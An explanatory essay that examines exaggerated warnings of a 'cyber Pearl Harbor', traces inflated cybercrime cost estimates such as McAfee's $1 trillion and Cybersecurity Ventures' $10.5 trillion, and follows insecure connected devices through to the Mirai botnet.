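Brito and Watkins argued that one fault in warnings of cyberwar was to describe espionage, flooded websites and attacks on power stations as a single threat. Officials had done the same when they spoke of Iraq's "weapons of mass destruction", which grouped chemical and biological weapons, the likelier danger, with far more destructive nuclear weapons. Almost all the public evidence about cyberwar concerned espionage and flooded websites. Clarke and Knake relied mostly on denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a website with more requests than it can handle, usually by using a botnet. A botnet is a large group of hijacked devices under one person's remote command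 (a 2026 warning about AI also concerned botnets). Denial-of-service attacks disrupted Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008, but blocking a bank's website doesn't show that an attacker could derail a train.

The other fault was asking the public to accept claims it could not check. In December 2008 a commission convened by CSIS, the think tank where Lewis worked, reported that America was losing a mostly secret battle, and that its opponents had mapped its weaknesses and planned their attacks. The commission had received classified briefings but published nothing that would let readers judge these claims. A few months later the *Wall Street Journal* reported, relying on anonymous intelligence officials, that Chinese and Russian hackers had penetrated the electrical grid and left software that could damage it. Senator Susan Collins cited that report when introducing a cybersecurity bill, much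 as Vice President Cheney had cited the newspaper report on Iraq's aluminium tubes.

Some claims turned out to be wrong when outsiders could check them. Clarke and Knake suggested that a computer worm had helped cause the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, but the two governments' joint investigation had already found that no malicious software contributed to it. Clarke and Knake also blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil, which three separate investigations there attributed to soot and dust on power-line insulators.

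Officials also presented counts of network "probes" as though they were counts of attacks. The CSIS commission wrote that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Other officials' figures ranged from thousands to 360 million, so they can hardly have been counting the same thing. Brito and Watkins likened a probe to trying a doorknob to see if the door is locked. Anyone can do it, automated programs do it constantly, and the count does not show how many probes led to a break-in. Panetta nevertheless told his New York audience that thousands of adversaries were probing the department's networks millions of times a day.

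In the late 1990s, hundreds of articles and reports repeated the claim that hackers had broken into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. George Smith traced the number in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998). The responsible agency had received about 500 reports of incidents and multiplied them by 500, because it assumed that people reported only 0.2 per cent of intrusions. Kevin Ziese, who had led the investigation of a well-known break-in at an Air Force laboratory, called the result bogus and said it included harmless queries and users' own mistakes.

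Brito and Watkins were right that these claims could not justify the laws their proponents wanted, but the Iraq comparison can mislead. Inspectors eventually searched Iraq and found no stockpiles, so the claimed danger did not exist, whereas foreign spies were inside American networks, as Brito and Watkins accepted. Officials could be expected to keep the evidence secret whether it was strong or weak, so their secrecy was a reason to withhold belief but did not show that they were wrong.

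### The "cyber-industrial complex"

President Eisenhower warned in 1961 about a "military-industrial complex" of armed forces and weapons makers with a shared interest in high spending. Brito and Watkins argued that a "cyber-industrial complex" was forming in the same way. Their best historical evidence is the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles that John F. Kennedy made an issue in the 1960 election. The US Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles, estimated that the Soviets had between 500 and 1,000, while the CIA estimated 50. Two years later, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviets still had fewer than 100 and the United States had 2,000.

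By 2011 defence firms facing cuts elsewhere had found a growing market in computer security. Analysts expected the American government to spend $10.5 billion a year on it by 2015. Lockheed Martin, Boeing and SAIC, among others, had opened cybersecurity divisions. SAIC had been involved for much longer. Smith noted that one of its executives, Duane Andrews, was a main author of a 1997 report that advised the Pentagon to put $580 million into security research.

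Mike McConnell is the clearest case of one person holding several roles. He ran the National Security Agency, America's electronic spying service, then became a vice president at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. While there, he told newspaper readers and Congress that the country would lose a cyberwar, and recommended re-engineering the internet so that governments could trace attackers more easily. Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe quoted McConnell in support of their cybersecurity bill. The bill's findings also cited Paul Kurtz, Clarke's partner in a security consultancy.

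Politicians competed for the jobs that the military's new Cyber Command would bring, and communities in eighteen states tried to win its headquarters. Bossier City, Louisiana, began building an $11 million "cyber fortress" with a moat. The headquarters went to Maryland. One of its senators, Barbara Mikulski, had declared that "we are at war", and its governor, Martin O'Malley, expected the command to bring more than 21,000 jobs. Local contractors looked forward to at least $15 billion of spending over five years.

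These examples show who gained from the warnings, but few show that the prospect of gain prompted them. A state that wins a military headquarters would have wanted it whatever the threat. Brito and Watkins had a cause too. They worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and were arguing against new regulation of internet providers and utilities. The missile gap suggests a better test than motive, which is to compare an interested party's estimate with one from people who would gain less from a large number. In 1998 Smith proposed a similar check, an assessment group whose staff had no financial ties to security firms, but nobody had set one up by the time Brito and Watkins wrote.

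### What people do when infrastructure fails

Lawson, a communication researcher at the University of Utah whose paper Mercatus also published, supposed for the sake of argument that hackers could destroy critical infrastructure. He asked whether society would then collapse, as the scenarios assumed.

Military planners had made that assumption before. In 1925 the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart argued that modern states were so interdependent that a sudden blow from the air could paralyse them. The bombing of dozens of cities in the Second World War killed enormous numbers of people, but post-war surveys found little chaos or looting. Britain, Germany and Italy all generated more electricity during the war than before it. Within a day of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, survivors had restored power to some areas, and staff from the city's twelve banks had gathered in one branch and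 begun making payments.

Later disasters followed a similar pattern. When the 2003 blackout left 50 million people without electricity for up to two days, New Yorkers volunteered to direct traffic. On 11 September 2001 nearly half a million people left Lower Manhattan in an unplanned evacuation. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005 there was some looting in New Orleans, but far more people helped one another. Lawson reasoned that since neither the 2001 attacks nor Katrina brought down the American economy, a "cyber-9/11" or "cyber-Katrina" was unlikely to.

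This is strong evidence against predictions of panic and social collapse. It is much weaker evidence that few people would die, and sceptics have sometimes confused the two claims. Lewis wrote that nobody died in the 2003 blackout, but Lawson had already cited a report of up to eleven deaths, and in 2012 the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated about ninety extra deaths in New York City alone. The blackouts that Lawson discussed also did not last for weeks, as they would if attackers permanently damaged generators. More recent work supports Lawson's main point. Johansmeyer (2025), who comes from the insurance industry, compared past blackouts and found growing evidence that fears of unrest after a cyberattack on the grid are misplaced.

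In a later book, Lawson names conflation and strategic ambiguity as tactics for selling fear of cyber-doom. Amit Yoran, a former head of cybersecurity at the US Department of Homeland Security, conflated unlike events when he claimed that a "cyber-9/11" had already happened, but slowly, citing the flooded websites in Estonia and thefts of government information. Panetta was ambiguous about the attacker, who might be "an aggressor nation or extremist group", which left listeners free to combine the abilities of a large state with the recklessness of a terrorist.

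Appropriation means borrowing the emotional force of an unrelated disaster, as senators did when they spoke of a "cyber-Katrina". Determinism, which is more a habit of thought than a tactic, is the belief that technology controls society, so that when machines fail, society must fail too. In Clarke and Knake's scenario, for example, broken cash machines lead to looted shops. Using any of these devices does not make a warning false, but each can make thin evidence seem sufficient.

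### What attackers have done since

Brito and Watkins had asked for a threat that the public could verify, and they accepted that Stuxnet, which appeared in 2010, was one. Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself between machines. It made uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran spin at damaging speeds while showing operators normal readings, and it probably destroyed about a thousand of them. This proved that code could wreck industrial equipment. But the attackers were almost certainly the United States and Israel, and Perera remarked that Americans now had trouble explaining why they were not the Japanese in the Pearl Harbor analogy.

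The first confirmed blackout caused by hackers came in December 2015. Russian attackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, until engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand. A year later another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

NotPetya did far more damage. The program destroyed data but was disguised as ransomware. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and within hours it spread around the world and paralysed companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the total cost at more than $10 billion. Such estimates are rough, but this one is about the same as the highest estimate for the 2003 blackout and less than a tenth of the cost of Katrina. The attack mostly harmed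 office computers and the businesses that depended on them, and did not derail trains or poison reservoirs.

In 2020 Lewis still thought criminals would leave infrastructure alone because there was little money in attacking it. In May 2021 a criminal gang infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for about five days as a precaution and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks and emptied thousands of petrol stations. This was closer to panic than most of Lawson's cases, although it soon passed. Lewis's statement that no one had ever died from a cyberattack is also out of date. A London hospital trust concluded that a delayed blood test contributed to a patient's death during a ransomware attack in 2024.

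Lists of famous attacks may make such attacks seem more common than they are. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness tried to count every publicly known cyber incident between rival states from 2001 to 2011. They found about 110 incidents, and only 20 of 126 pairs of active rivals had used cyberattacks against each other. On a five-point scale of severity, with deaths at the top, no incident scored above the middle. The data omit attacks by criminals and operations that stayed secret, and end before NotPetya, so they are better evidence of how states behaved in that decade than of what states could have done.

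Valeriano has since objected to comparing the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020, in which Russian spies entered American government networks through a software update, to Pearl Harbor. He treats the intrusion as espionage, and points out that Japan attacked in 1941 because it was desperate to remove the United States as a threat to its operations in the Pacific.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a harder test. Clarke and Knake had suggested that earlier Russian attacks were crude because Moscow was saving its best weapons for a war involving NATO and the United States. As the invasion began, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and in December 2023 they cut off service from Ukraine's largest mobile operator for days. But missiles damaged the power grid much more than hackers did. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday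 warnings do more harm than good* (2024) concluded that cyberattacks had not dominated the war as many people had predicted, or caused systemic collapse. This was partly because Ukraine had spent years improving its defences and had help from Western governments and companies. Clarke and Knake's prediction has never been strictly tested, because NATO was not fighting.

The best support for these warnings now comes from Chinese hacking in the United States. American agencies said in 2024 that a group they call Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. The intelligence agencies' 2025 annual threat assessment, as quoted by MeriTalk, described this as a campaign to gain access in advance "for attacks during crisis or conflict". The latest assessment, released on 18 March 2026 (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence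 Community*, 2026), still ranks China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to American infrastructure networks, according to WaterISAC's *The U.S. Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment*.

That assessment, however, does not mention Volt Typhoon by name, an omission that BISI considers significant in its *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*. The omission is not evidence that the intruders have left. *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026), published in The National Interest, accuses the agencies of understating cyber risks, after two decades in which officials were accused of exaggerating them.

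### How much the quiet years prove

People who expect a catastrophe reply that its absence so far is weak evidence, because such an event would be rare. This is right only if the annual risk is low. If the chance of a cyber Pearl Harbor is the same every year, *p*, then the chance of getting from 1991 to 2026 without one is (1 − *p*)³⁵. If *p* were 20 per cent, a quiet period that long would occur about once in 2,500 tries; at 8 per cent, about one time in twenty; and at 2 per cent, about half the time. So the record is strong evidence against the view that an attack was imminent throughout, but hardly any evidence against an annual risk of 1 or 2 per cent, which would still justify a good deal of spending.

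The chance has probably changed, though. More equipment is connected than in 1991, and more countries have trained hackers. The chance also depends on politics. Lewis argues that the states able to launch a catastrophic attack do not want to, because they would expect devastating retaliation. Stewart Baker, a former senior official at the National Security Agency, prefers to judge adversaries by their capabilities rather than their intentions. He told The Christian Science Monitor, in *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'*, that any country good at spying through computers could cause something that felt like a Pearl Harbor. If Lewis is right about why the attack has not come, its absence so far is little guide to what would happen in a war between the United States and China, when much of that restraint might disappear. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis worried in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities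 of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that states were already getting closer to causing death and major destruction in peacetime.

People can also use the same reply to defend a mistaken theory. Lawson records that when blackouts in New York in the 1930s caused little disorder, advocates of bombing answered that a deliberate attack would be different. The Second World War proved them wrong. Ukraine's experience is a similar but smaller test of the claim that hackers can paralyse a country, and it is stronger evidence than decades in which nobody tried.

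It is hard to believe that American cyber defences alone prevented a catastrophe, though some warners could say that their warnings worked. Perera considered this possibility and thought that American networks had become more secure. But Congress never passed the bill that Panetta called essential. President Obama ordered voluntary standards for infrastructure in 2013, yet attackers still got into Colonial Pipeline eight years later through an old account with a single stolen password.

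### Where the warners and the sceptics went wrong

People who warned of catastrophic cyberattacks were largely right about the kind of danger. States have attacked power grids through computers, and have hidden in one another's infrastructure in case of war. Some sceptics were wrong about this. Smith argued in 1998 that viruses had not proved useful as weapons and probably never would, twelve years before Stuxnet was discovered. Brito and Watkins dismissed as speculation the claim that enemies had already made preparations to attack the American grid. The claim was speculative given the public evidence in 2011, but the US government has since described Chinese intrusions with that purpose. The warnings about terrorists were wrong, since terrorists have never carried out a major attack of this sort.

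The predictions greatly overstated the scale of the damage. Clarke and Knake imagined thousands of deaths within 15 minutes. The costliest real attack destroyed data and interrupted business, and the attacks on electricity supplies caused shorter blackouts than many storms do. A war between great powers could still bring much worse attacks, but the public evidence gives little reason to expect society to collapse even then.

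Their timing was even worse. Gorelick's "at some point" can never be proved wrong, but it is also useless for deciding how much to spend this year. Panetta called October 2012 a "pre-9/11 moment", and fourteen years later the attack he described has not happened. In a commentary, *Is Pearl Harbor Still a Valid Cyber Metaphor* (C4ISRNET, 2019), Lawson and Middleton agreed that infrastructure needed better protection but called the continued talk of doom a dangerous distraction. They note in their study that many people complained after 2016 that American officials had been watching for an attack on the power grid while Russian hackers stole politicians' emails and leaked them during a presidential election.

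## Estimates of what cybercrime costs

Criminals steal money through computers every day, and many victims know roughly how much they lost, so cybercrime offers a rare chance to measure exaggeration in dollars. By contrast, nobody can check a warning of a cyber Pearl Harbor until the attack comes. The two most famous estimates of cybercrime's yearly cost, $1 trillion and $10.5 trillion, came from companies that benefit when people worry about hackers, and outsiders have since traced both to their origins.

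### McAfee's trillion dollars

In 2008 the anti-virus company McAfee commissioned a survey of about 1,000 technology executives around the world. It put a public relations official, Sal Viveros, in charge and had researchers at Purdue University analyse the answers and help write the report. On average, the executives said their companies had lost $4.6 million worth of intellectual property, such as designs and formulas, that year.

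The report contained no worldwide total. McAfee added one in the headline of its press release, which put losses at more than $1 trillion. It issued the release in January 2009, during the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. Three years later, Viveros explained the figure to Maass and Rajagopalan (2012), who were investigating it for the non-profit newsroom ProPublica. He said that people had kept asking for a total, so a group of McAfee's technology, marketing and sales staff multiplied the average loss per company by the number of similar companies in the countries surveyed. At $4.6 million each, about 217,000 companies would have to be affected for losses to reach $1 trillion. McAfee had answers from about 1,000, and those executives were estimating the value of information that their companies often still had, because thieves had only copied it.

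The Purdue researchers disowned the number. Jackie Rees Ulmer, who saw a draft of the press release a few days before its release, recalled telling McAfee of her concern. Viveros said that Purdue never called the figure unsupportable. Eugene Spafford, who headed the Purdue centre, said he was "really kind of appalled". Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer who found himself listed as a contributor, called the number's intellectual quality "below abysmal".

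By then the figure had spread widely. In May 2009 President Obama said in a speech that criminals had stolen up to $1 trillion of intellectual property in a year, and the government review he was presenting cited McAfee's press release in a footnote. Melissa Hathaway, who led the review, told the reporters that she had trusted the figure because it seemed to come from Purdue, and that she mostly stopped using it when she found no proven method behind it. A 2025 claim that AI was involved in 80 per cent of ransomware attacks also used a university's name for credibility. General Keith Alexander, the director of the National Security Agency, repeated the $1 trillion figure in July 2012 while urging Congress to pass a cybersecurity law. Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins, the main sponsors of the bill that Panetta would later support, had already repeated it.

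Alexander also said that intellectual property theft cost American companies $250 billion a year, and cited the vendor Symantec. Maass and Rajagopalan tried to find the source. Symantec had taken the number from a paper that cited a 2003 speech by the director of the FBI. The FBI said it had not produced the number and referred the reporters to a document that cited the US Trade Representative. That office also denied producing it and suggested a paper by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which cited the FBI. The figure reached the Senate floor even though its origin was unknown, which could have happened without anyone lying.

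McAfee later cut its worldwide figure to $300 billion and sponsored a study by CSIS (2013), the Washington think tank, that put American losses at $100 billion a year. In 2020 McAfee and CSIS returned to a worldwide figure of about $1 trillion, but this followed more than a decade of growth in online business and does not support the original estimate.

### The forecast of $10.5 trillion

Steve Morgan, founder of the research and publishing firm Cybersecurity Ventures, argued in *McAfee Vastly Underestimates The Cost Of Cybercrime* (2020) that McAfee's first estimate, $1 trillion, had been "on the money". A month earlier, he had published the forecast that has since become the standard figure, in *Cybercrime To Cost The World $10.5 Trillion Annually By 2025* (2020). He started with $6 trillion for 2021 and added 15 per cent a year for four years (6 × 1.15⁴ ≈ 10.5). He had derived the $6 trillion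 from a figure of $3 trillion for 2015.

Warner (2021), in *Say $6 Trillion Again ... I DARE you*, traced the $3 trillion to its source. Cybersecurity Ventures had taken it from a Microsoft blog post, which attributed it to the World Economic Forum. In 2014 the Forum and the consultancy McKinsey had estimated that the world might fail to gain about $3 trillion in economic value, in total, by 2020 if attackers outpaced defenders and governments and companies reacted with rules that slowed the adoption of new technology. The figure was therefore a cumulative total for a hypothetical scenario, not a measure of annual losses to criminals. According to Warner, Cybersecurity Ventures justified doubling it by pointing to the growing number of internet users.

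Warner also noticed that the firm expected ransomware to cost $20 billion in 2021, a three-hundredth of its total, and asked what made up the rest. Morgan lists other costs, including lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations, but gives no figure for any of them.

In May 2025 the firm published its report for the year the forecast covered, *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025). Braue repeated the $10.5 trillion figure unchanged, without any measurement of what criminals had done since the forecast. He cut the expected growth from 15 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent, explaining that "there is only so much money to steal".

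Security companies paid for these reports. The Herjavec Group sponsored the 2017 edition, the vendor INTRUSION sponsored the 2020 forecast, and the consultancy Secure Anchor sponsored the 2025 one. Secure Anchor's founder, Eric Cole, told the firm's magazine that calling cybercrime a trillion-dollar problem "wakes people up". Sponsorship does not make a number wrong, and Warner's objections would apply whoever had published it. McAfee's behaviour is more revealing, because the company quoted Morgan's $6 trillion in its marketing after lowering its own estimate to $300 billion, a twentieth of that figure.

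People with no products to sell also repeated the forecast. In a video for the World Economic Forum's *Cybersecurity 2024* (2024), Despina Spanou, a senior European Commission official, said that cybercrime would cost 10 trillion euros in 2025.

Reported losses are far smaller. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $20.877 billion for 2025, up 26 per cent on the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The forecast is about 500 times as large, but that ratio alone proves nothing, because the two numbers measure different things. The FBI adds up what people, most of them in the United States, say they have lost. It mostly leaves out the cost of repairs, lost working time and defences. Very little of the FBI's total comes from computer break-ins. Fraud accounts for 85 per cent, with investment scams alone at $8.6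 billion, while data breaches come to $435 million.

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for GovAI, a non-profit that researches the governance of AI, is the best recent attempt to adjust for some of these differences. It notes that the world economy is 3.8 times the size of America's, and cites estimates that victims report between 10 and 18 per cent of cybercrimes. Multiplying the FBI's 2025 total by 3.8, and then by ten for unreported crime, gives about $790 billion. To reach $10.5 trillion, indirect costs and defences would have to add almost $10 trillion, more than 8 per cent of the world's annual output, and nobody has shown that they add that much.

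### How one answer can add $10 billion

Most estimates of cybercrime losses depend on surveys, because no authority has a record of every crime. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, explains why such surveys go wrong even when the people running them are honest.

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people how much they lost to online crime last year, and use the answers to estimate losses in a country of 200 million. Each respondent represents 200,000 people, so the researchers multiply each reported loss by 200,000. If one person who lost nothing claims to have lost $50,000, that answer adds $10 billion ($50,000 × 200,000) to the national estimate.

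In a survey about height, errors roughly cancel because some people overstate their height and others understate it. Reported cybercrime losses are different because they cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit. A victim who forgets a $500 loss lowers the total by only $500, so it would take a hundred such victims to cancel one false claim of $50,000. A survey of 1,000 people may not include a hundred victims.

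The problem is worse for rare crimes. If 1 per cent of people suffer a certain crime and another 1 per cent habitually make things up, half of the reported victims may be inventing their losses. Victims may also be more likely than other people to answer a survey about crime. If they are five times as likely, the survey will find about five times too many of them. Florêncio and Herley suspected this bias in a 2007 survey by Gartner, the research firm that had promoted concern about Y2K. The survey found ten times as many victims of phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords) as other methods did.

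Their best example is a 2006 survey in which the US Federal Trade Commission asked about 5,000 people about identity theft and estimated losses at $15.6 billion. Its staff had excluded two answers, one of them a claim of $999,999 for stolen "intellectual property". Including both would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate. The Commission's figures for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, and it is hard to believe that losses fell by two-thirds and then more than tripled.

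Florêncio and Herley concluded that nobody should trust the surveys they examined. Their employer sold the software that criminals most often attacked, so it had some reason to welcome low estimates, but anyone can check their arithmetic. False answers push an estimate up, but a small survey of honest people will more often come out too low than too high, because a few victims suffer most of the losses and the sample will probably miss them. The two errors do not reliably offset each other. Researchers can remove suspicious answers, as the Commission did, but this does not correct for the victims a survey missed.

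### What independent researchers found

In 2011 Detica, a subsidiary of the defence company BAE, estimated that cybercrime cost Britain the equivalent of $43 billion a year, or 1.8 per cent of its output. The largest part was intellectual property theft. Clayton (2012) explained in *Measuring Cybercrime* that Detica had calculated this part as a percentage of companies' turnover. Britain's Ministry of Defence asked a group of academics for a second opinion.

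*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, estimates costs separately for three kinds of crime and deliberately gives no single total. The three kinds are old crimes that people now commit online, such as tax fraud, crimes that the internet has changed, such as card fraud, and crimes that exist only because of computers. For each, the study separates victims' losses from society's spending on defence. Tax and welfare fraud cost each citizen hundreds of dollars a year, card and bank fraud cost tens of dollars, and purely computer-based crimes cost well under a dollar. Clayton (2020), a co-author, put defence spending at around $100 a person. One botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on stopping spam.

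The group recommended spending less on anti-virus software and more on catching the few gangs responsible. This may be good advice, but comparing losses with spending on defences cannot show that it is. Losses might be small because people spend so much on protection, a problem known as the prevention paradox. Spammers' income is also a poor measure of how unpleasant email would be without filters.

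Anderson, Barton and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and found much the same pattern of costs, even though smartphones had replaced PCs for most people. Payment fraud had doubled, but card sales had grown faster. According to the group's own account, *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2019), surveys in several countries had also confirmed the team's earlier guess that about half of all crime now happened online. The researchers thought the vendors' totals were absurd but agreed that cybercrime was common.

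In *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016), Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute, analysed more than 12,000 incidents from a commercial database, although only a minority had cost figures. A typical incident cost the company that suffered it less than $200,000, or about 0.4 per cent of its annual revenue. Retailers lose a larger share of revenue to shoplifting and stock errors. Romanosky suggested that companies invest little in security because incidents cost them little. His figure leaves out much of the harm to customers whose data leaked. It also cannot be used to estimate the total cost of incidents, because a handful of disasters may account for most of it.

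IBM, which sells security services, found an average cost of $4.88 million per data breach in its 2024 survey of 604 organisations. The British government's 2025 survey of 2,180 businesses found that the worst incident of the year cost an average of £8,260 among firms that had suffered any harm from an attack. Both figures can be accurate, because IBM studies organisations that have had a substantial breach, while most British businesses are small and most of their incidents are minor. But a small business owner who sees the IBM figure in an advertisement will get the wrong idea of what an attack is likely to cost.

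*Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), by Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest, found that American data breaches had not become bigger or more frequent over ten years, contrary to another common claim. The paper used breaches listed by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group, and fitted a statistical model to the number of records exposed and the number of breaches per day. Most breaches were small and a few were gigantic. When sizes are distributed this way, record-breaking breaches will occur from time to time even if nothing is getting worse, and each one will look like the start of a trend. The data covered only breaches that became public. They ended in 2015, so the study does not show whether breaches have become bigger or more frequent since.

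Organisations with no security products to sell can also publish implausible totals. In 2018 other researchers at RAND published three models of the global cost, which produced totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The model behind the $10.1 trillion figure treated every asset as exposed to attack, even cornfields. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that the models estimated what attackers could destroy rather than what they do destroy, and that the highest figure would be about 22 per cent of the world's output. Anyone quoting RAND's totals as actual losses would exaggerate as badly as Cybersecurity Ventures.

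Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates before making their own. They scaled up the British government survey to estimate that cybercrime costs businesses about $200 billion a year. They estimated about another $200 billion for individuals, using a 2020 survey of some 10,000 Americans, which Herley, the critic of such surveys, had helped to design. They then added $100 billion for defences, for a total of about $500 billion, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

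The interval is justifiably wide, because about a hundred victims of bank and card fraud account for more than three-quarters of the average loss in the American survey. Florêncio and Herley had described this weakness. Lukosiute and colleagues also state that the crimes in the survey made up 14 per cent of cybercrime in 2024, but their formula for losses to individuals uses an older figure of 30 per cent. With 14 per cent, those losses would be about $440 billion and the total roughly $740 billion. That is still less than a tenth of Cybersecurity Ventures' $10.5 trillion, though the larger figure includes indirect costs that Lukosiute and colleagues left out.

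Lukosiute and colleagues wanted a baseline for the cost of cybercrime because some AI developers have defined catastrophic damage as hundreds of billions of dollars. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, AI would have to increase it by 20 per cent to add $100 billion. If it costs $10.5 trillion, an increase of about 1 per cent would be enough, so a company or regulator that believed the larger figure would class a change too small to notice as catastrophic. Lukosiute and colleagues acknowledge that even a 20 per cent rise would not show up in current statistics.

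### Victims who never report

Vendors reasonably object to police figures on the grounds that most victims never call the police. Some are ashamed, some expect no help, and companies fear for their reputations. The head of the FBI's complaint centre said its complaints for 2016 represented only 10 to 12 per cent of American victims, and Britain's National Crime Agency estimates a reporting rate of about 14 per cent for fraud. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America, which campaigns for stronger protections, estimates the true American loss in 2025 at $148.2 billion, more than seven times the FBI's total.

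Multiplying in this way can overstate losses. People who lose their life savings are probably more likely to file a complaint than people who lose $50, so unreported crimes may involve smaller losses than reported ones. If 90 per cent of the losses are already reported to the FBI, the estimated worldwide total for 2024 falls from about $630 billion to $70 billion. Some victims also get their money back. In certain cases where criminals trick a business into sending a payment, an FBI team freezes or recovers about 70 per cent of the money.

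Other losses are never recorded. A company may never discover that a foreign government has copied its designs, and if it does, it may not know what they were worth to the thief. Lukosiute and colleagues left out such thefts because they could not find a reliable way to price them. True losses are therefore almost certainly well above the FBI's figure, but losses of unknown size don't support any particular estimate, including McAfee's.

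### Whose threats vendors report

Vendors also publish thousands of reports on individual hacking groups, which scholars and governments use to learn who is attacking whom. In *A Tale of Two Cybers* (2020), Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay compared more than 600 reports that security firms published between 2009 and 2019 with the output of independent research centres. Only about 13 per cent of the commercial reports discussed attacks on civil society, such as human rights organisations, journalists and activists, and far fewer made those attacks their main subject. The firms mostly wrote about sophisticated attacks on governments and large companies, which can afford expensive protection.

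Deibert runs the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, which specialises in attacks on civil society, so he gains if people think others neglect the subject. The independent centres also choose their cases, and their reports cannot show what share of all attacks hits activists. The three authors supplemented the count with case studies of operations against civil society, tracing what the firms had reported and left out. Their explanation, that a threat report serves partly as an advertisement, fits the firms' incentives.

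Unlike the bias behind the trillion-dollar figures, this one makes some threats look smaller than they are. A dissident whose phone a government has hacked is unlikely to become a customer, so vendors have less reason to report the attack. Discounting every threat that vendors describe would not account for the attacks they leave out.

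## Insecure connected devices

Anyone can check whether a camera still accepts its factory password by trying it, whereas nobody has found a reliable way to measure what cybercrime costs the world. In 2010 Ang Cui and Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University tried factory passwords on devices across large parts of the internet. The passwords worked on more than 540,000 routers, cameras and other devices, about 13 per cent of those they had found. Cui and Stolfo warned that attackers could take over such devices in large numbers.

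The Internet of Things (IoT) refers to everyday devices with a network connection, such as cameras, routers and refrigerators. Makers often gave every unit of a model the same password, and many owners never changed it. In a January 2014 essay for *Wired*, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that insecure devices would be hard to fix because the companies that made the chips, assembled the devices and sold them under their brands each had little reason to keep old software up to date. Owners often had no way to install updates. He predicted a disaster once hackers realised that routers were easier to break into than computers.

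In 2011 Cui founded a company that sells protection for such devices, so he came to profit from the warning. In 2012 an anonymous researcher with nothing to sell confirmed it by taking control of about 420,000 devices, using blank passwords and obvious ones such as "admin", and making them map the internet. The researcher could not claim credit for this because it was illegal.

In late 2013 the American security vendor IID predicted that someone would commit the first murder by hacking a connected device before the end of 2014. Europol, the European Union's police agency, quoted the prediction in its 2014 report on online crime. No such murder came to light that year, but the idea had some basis. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek cut the power of a Jeep from miles away while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving it on an American highway. The manufacturer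 then recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

### The refrigerator that sent spam

In January 2014 Proofpoint, an email security vendor, announced that it had found household gadgets sending spam. Over two weeks it had counted more than 750,000 malicious emails from more than 100,000 devices, including routers, televisions and at least one refrigerator, which was the subject of most headlines.

The technology site Ars Technica soon questioned how Proofpoint could know this, since the company had not obtained a copy of any malware running on the gadgets. A week after the announcement, the rival vendor Symantec traced the spam to a known botnet of Windows PCs and explained how an investigator could mistake a refrigerator for the source. A home router normally shares one internet address among all the devices in a house, so an email from an infected laptop appears to come from the same address as the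 refrigerator. If the investigator then connects to that address, the router may pass the connection to the refrigerator, which responds with its own control page.

Symantec sold software for protecting PCs, which gave it a reason to keep attention on them. But any engineer can check its explanation, which depends on how home networks work. Proofpoint's evidence was not enough to distinguish a refrigerator from a laptop on the same network. Symantec also agreed that the general danger was real. It had been tracking Darlloz, a worm that infected routers and cameras, and by March 2014 had counted about 31,000 infected devices.

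### Mirai

Mirai, a program that appeared in August 2016, did what Cui and Stolfo had warned of. An infected device contacted internet addresses at random, looking for other devices that allowed remote logins. When it found one, it tried common factory usernames and passwords. If a pair worked, the attackers' server loaded Mirai onto the new device, which began searching too, so the botnet grew faster as it got larger. The early version had only 64 pairs to try, according to DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), which draws on a 2017 study that the internet company Cloudflare took part in. Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and had reached its peak of more than 600,000 by November. Most were cameras, video recorders and routers.

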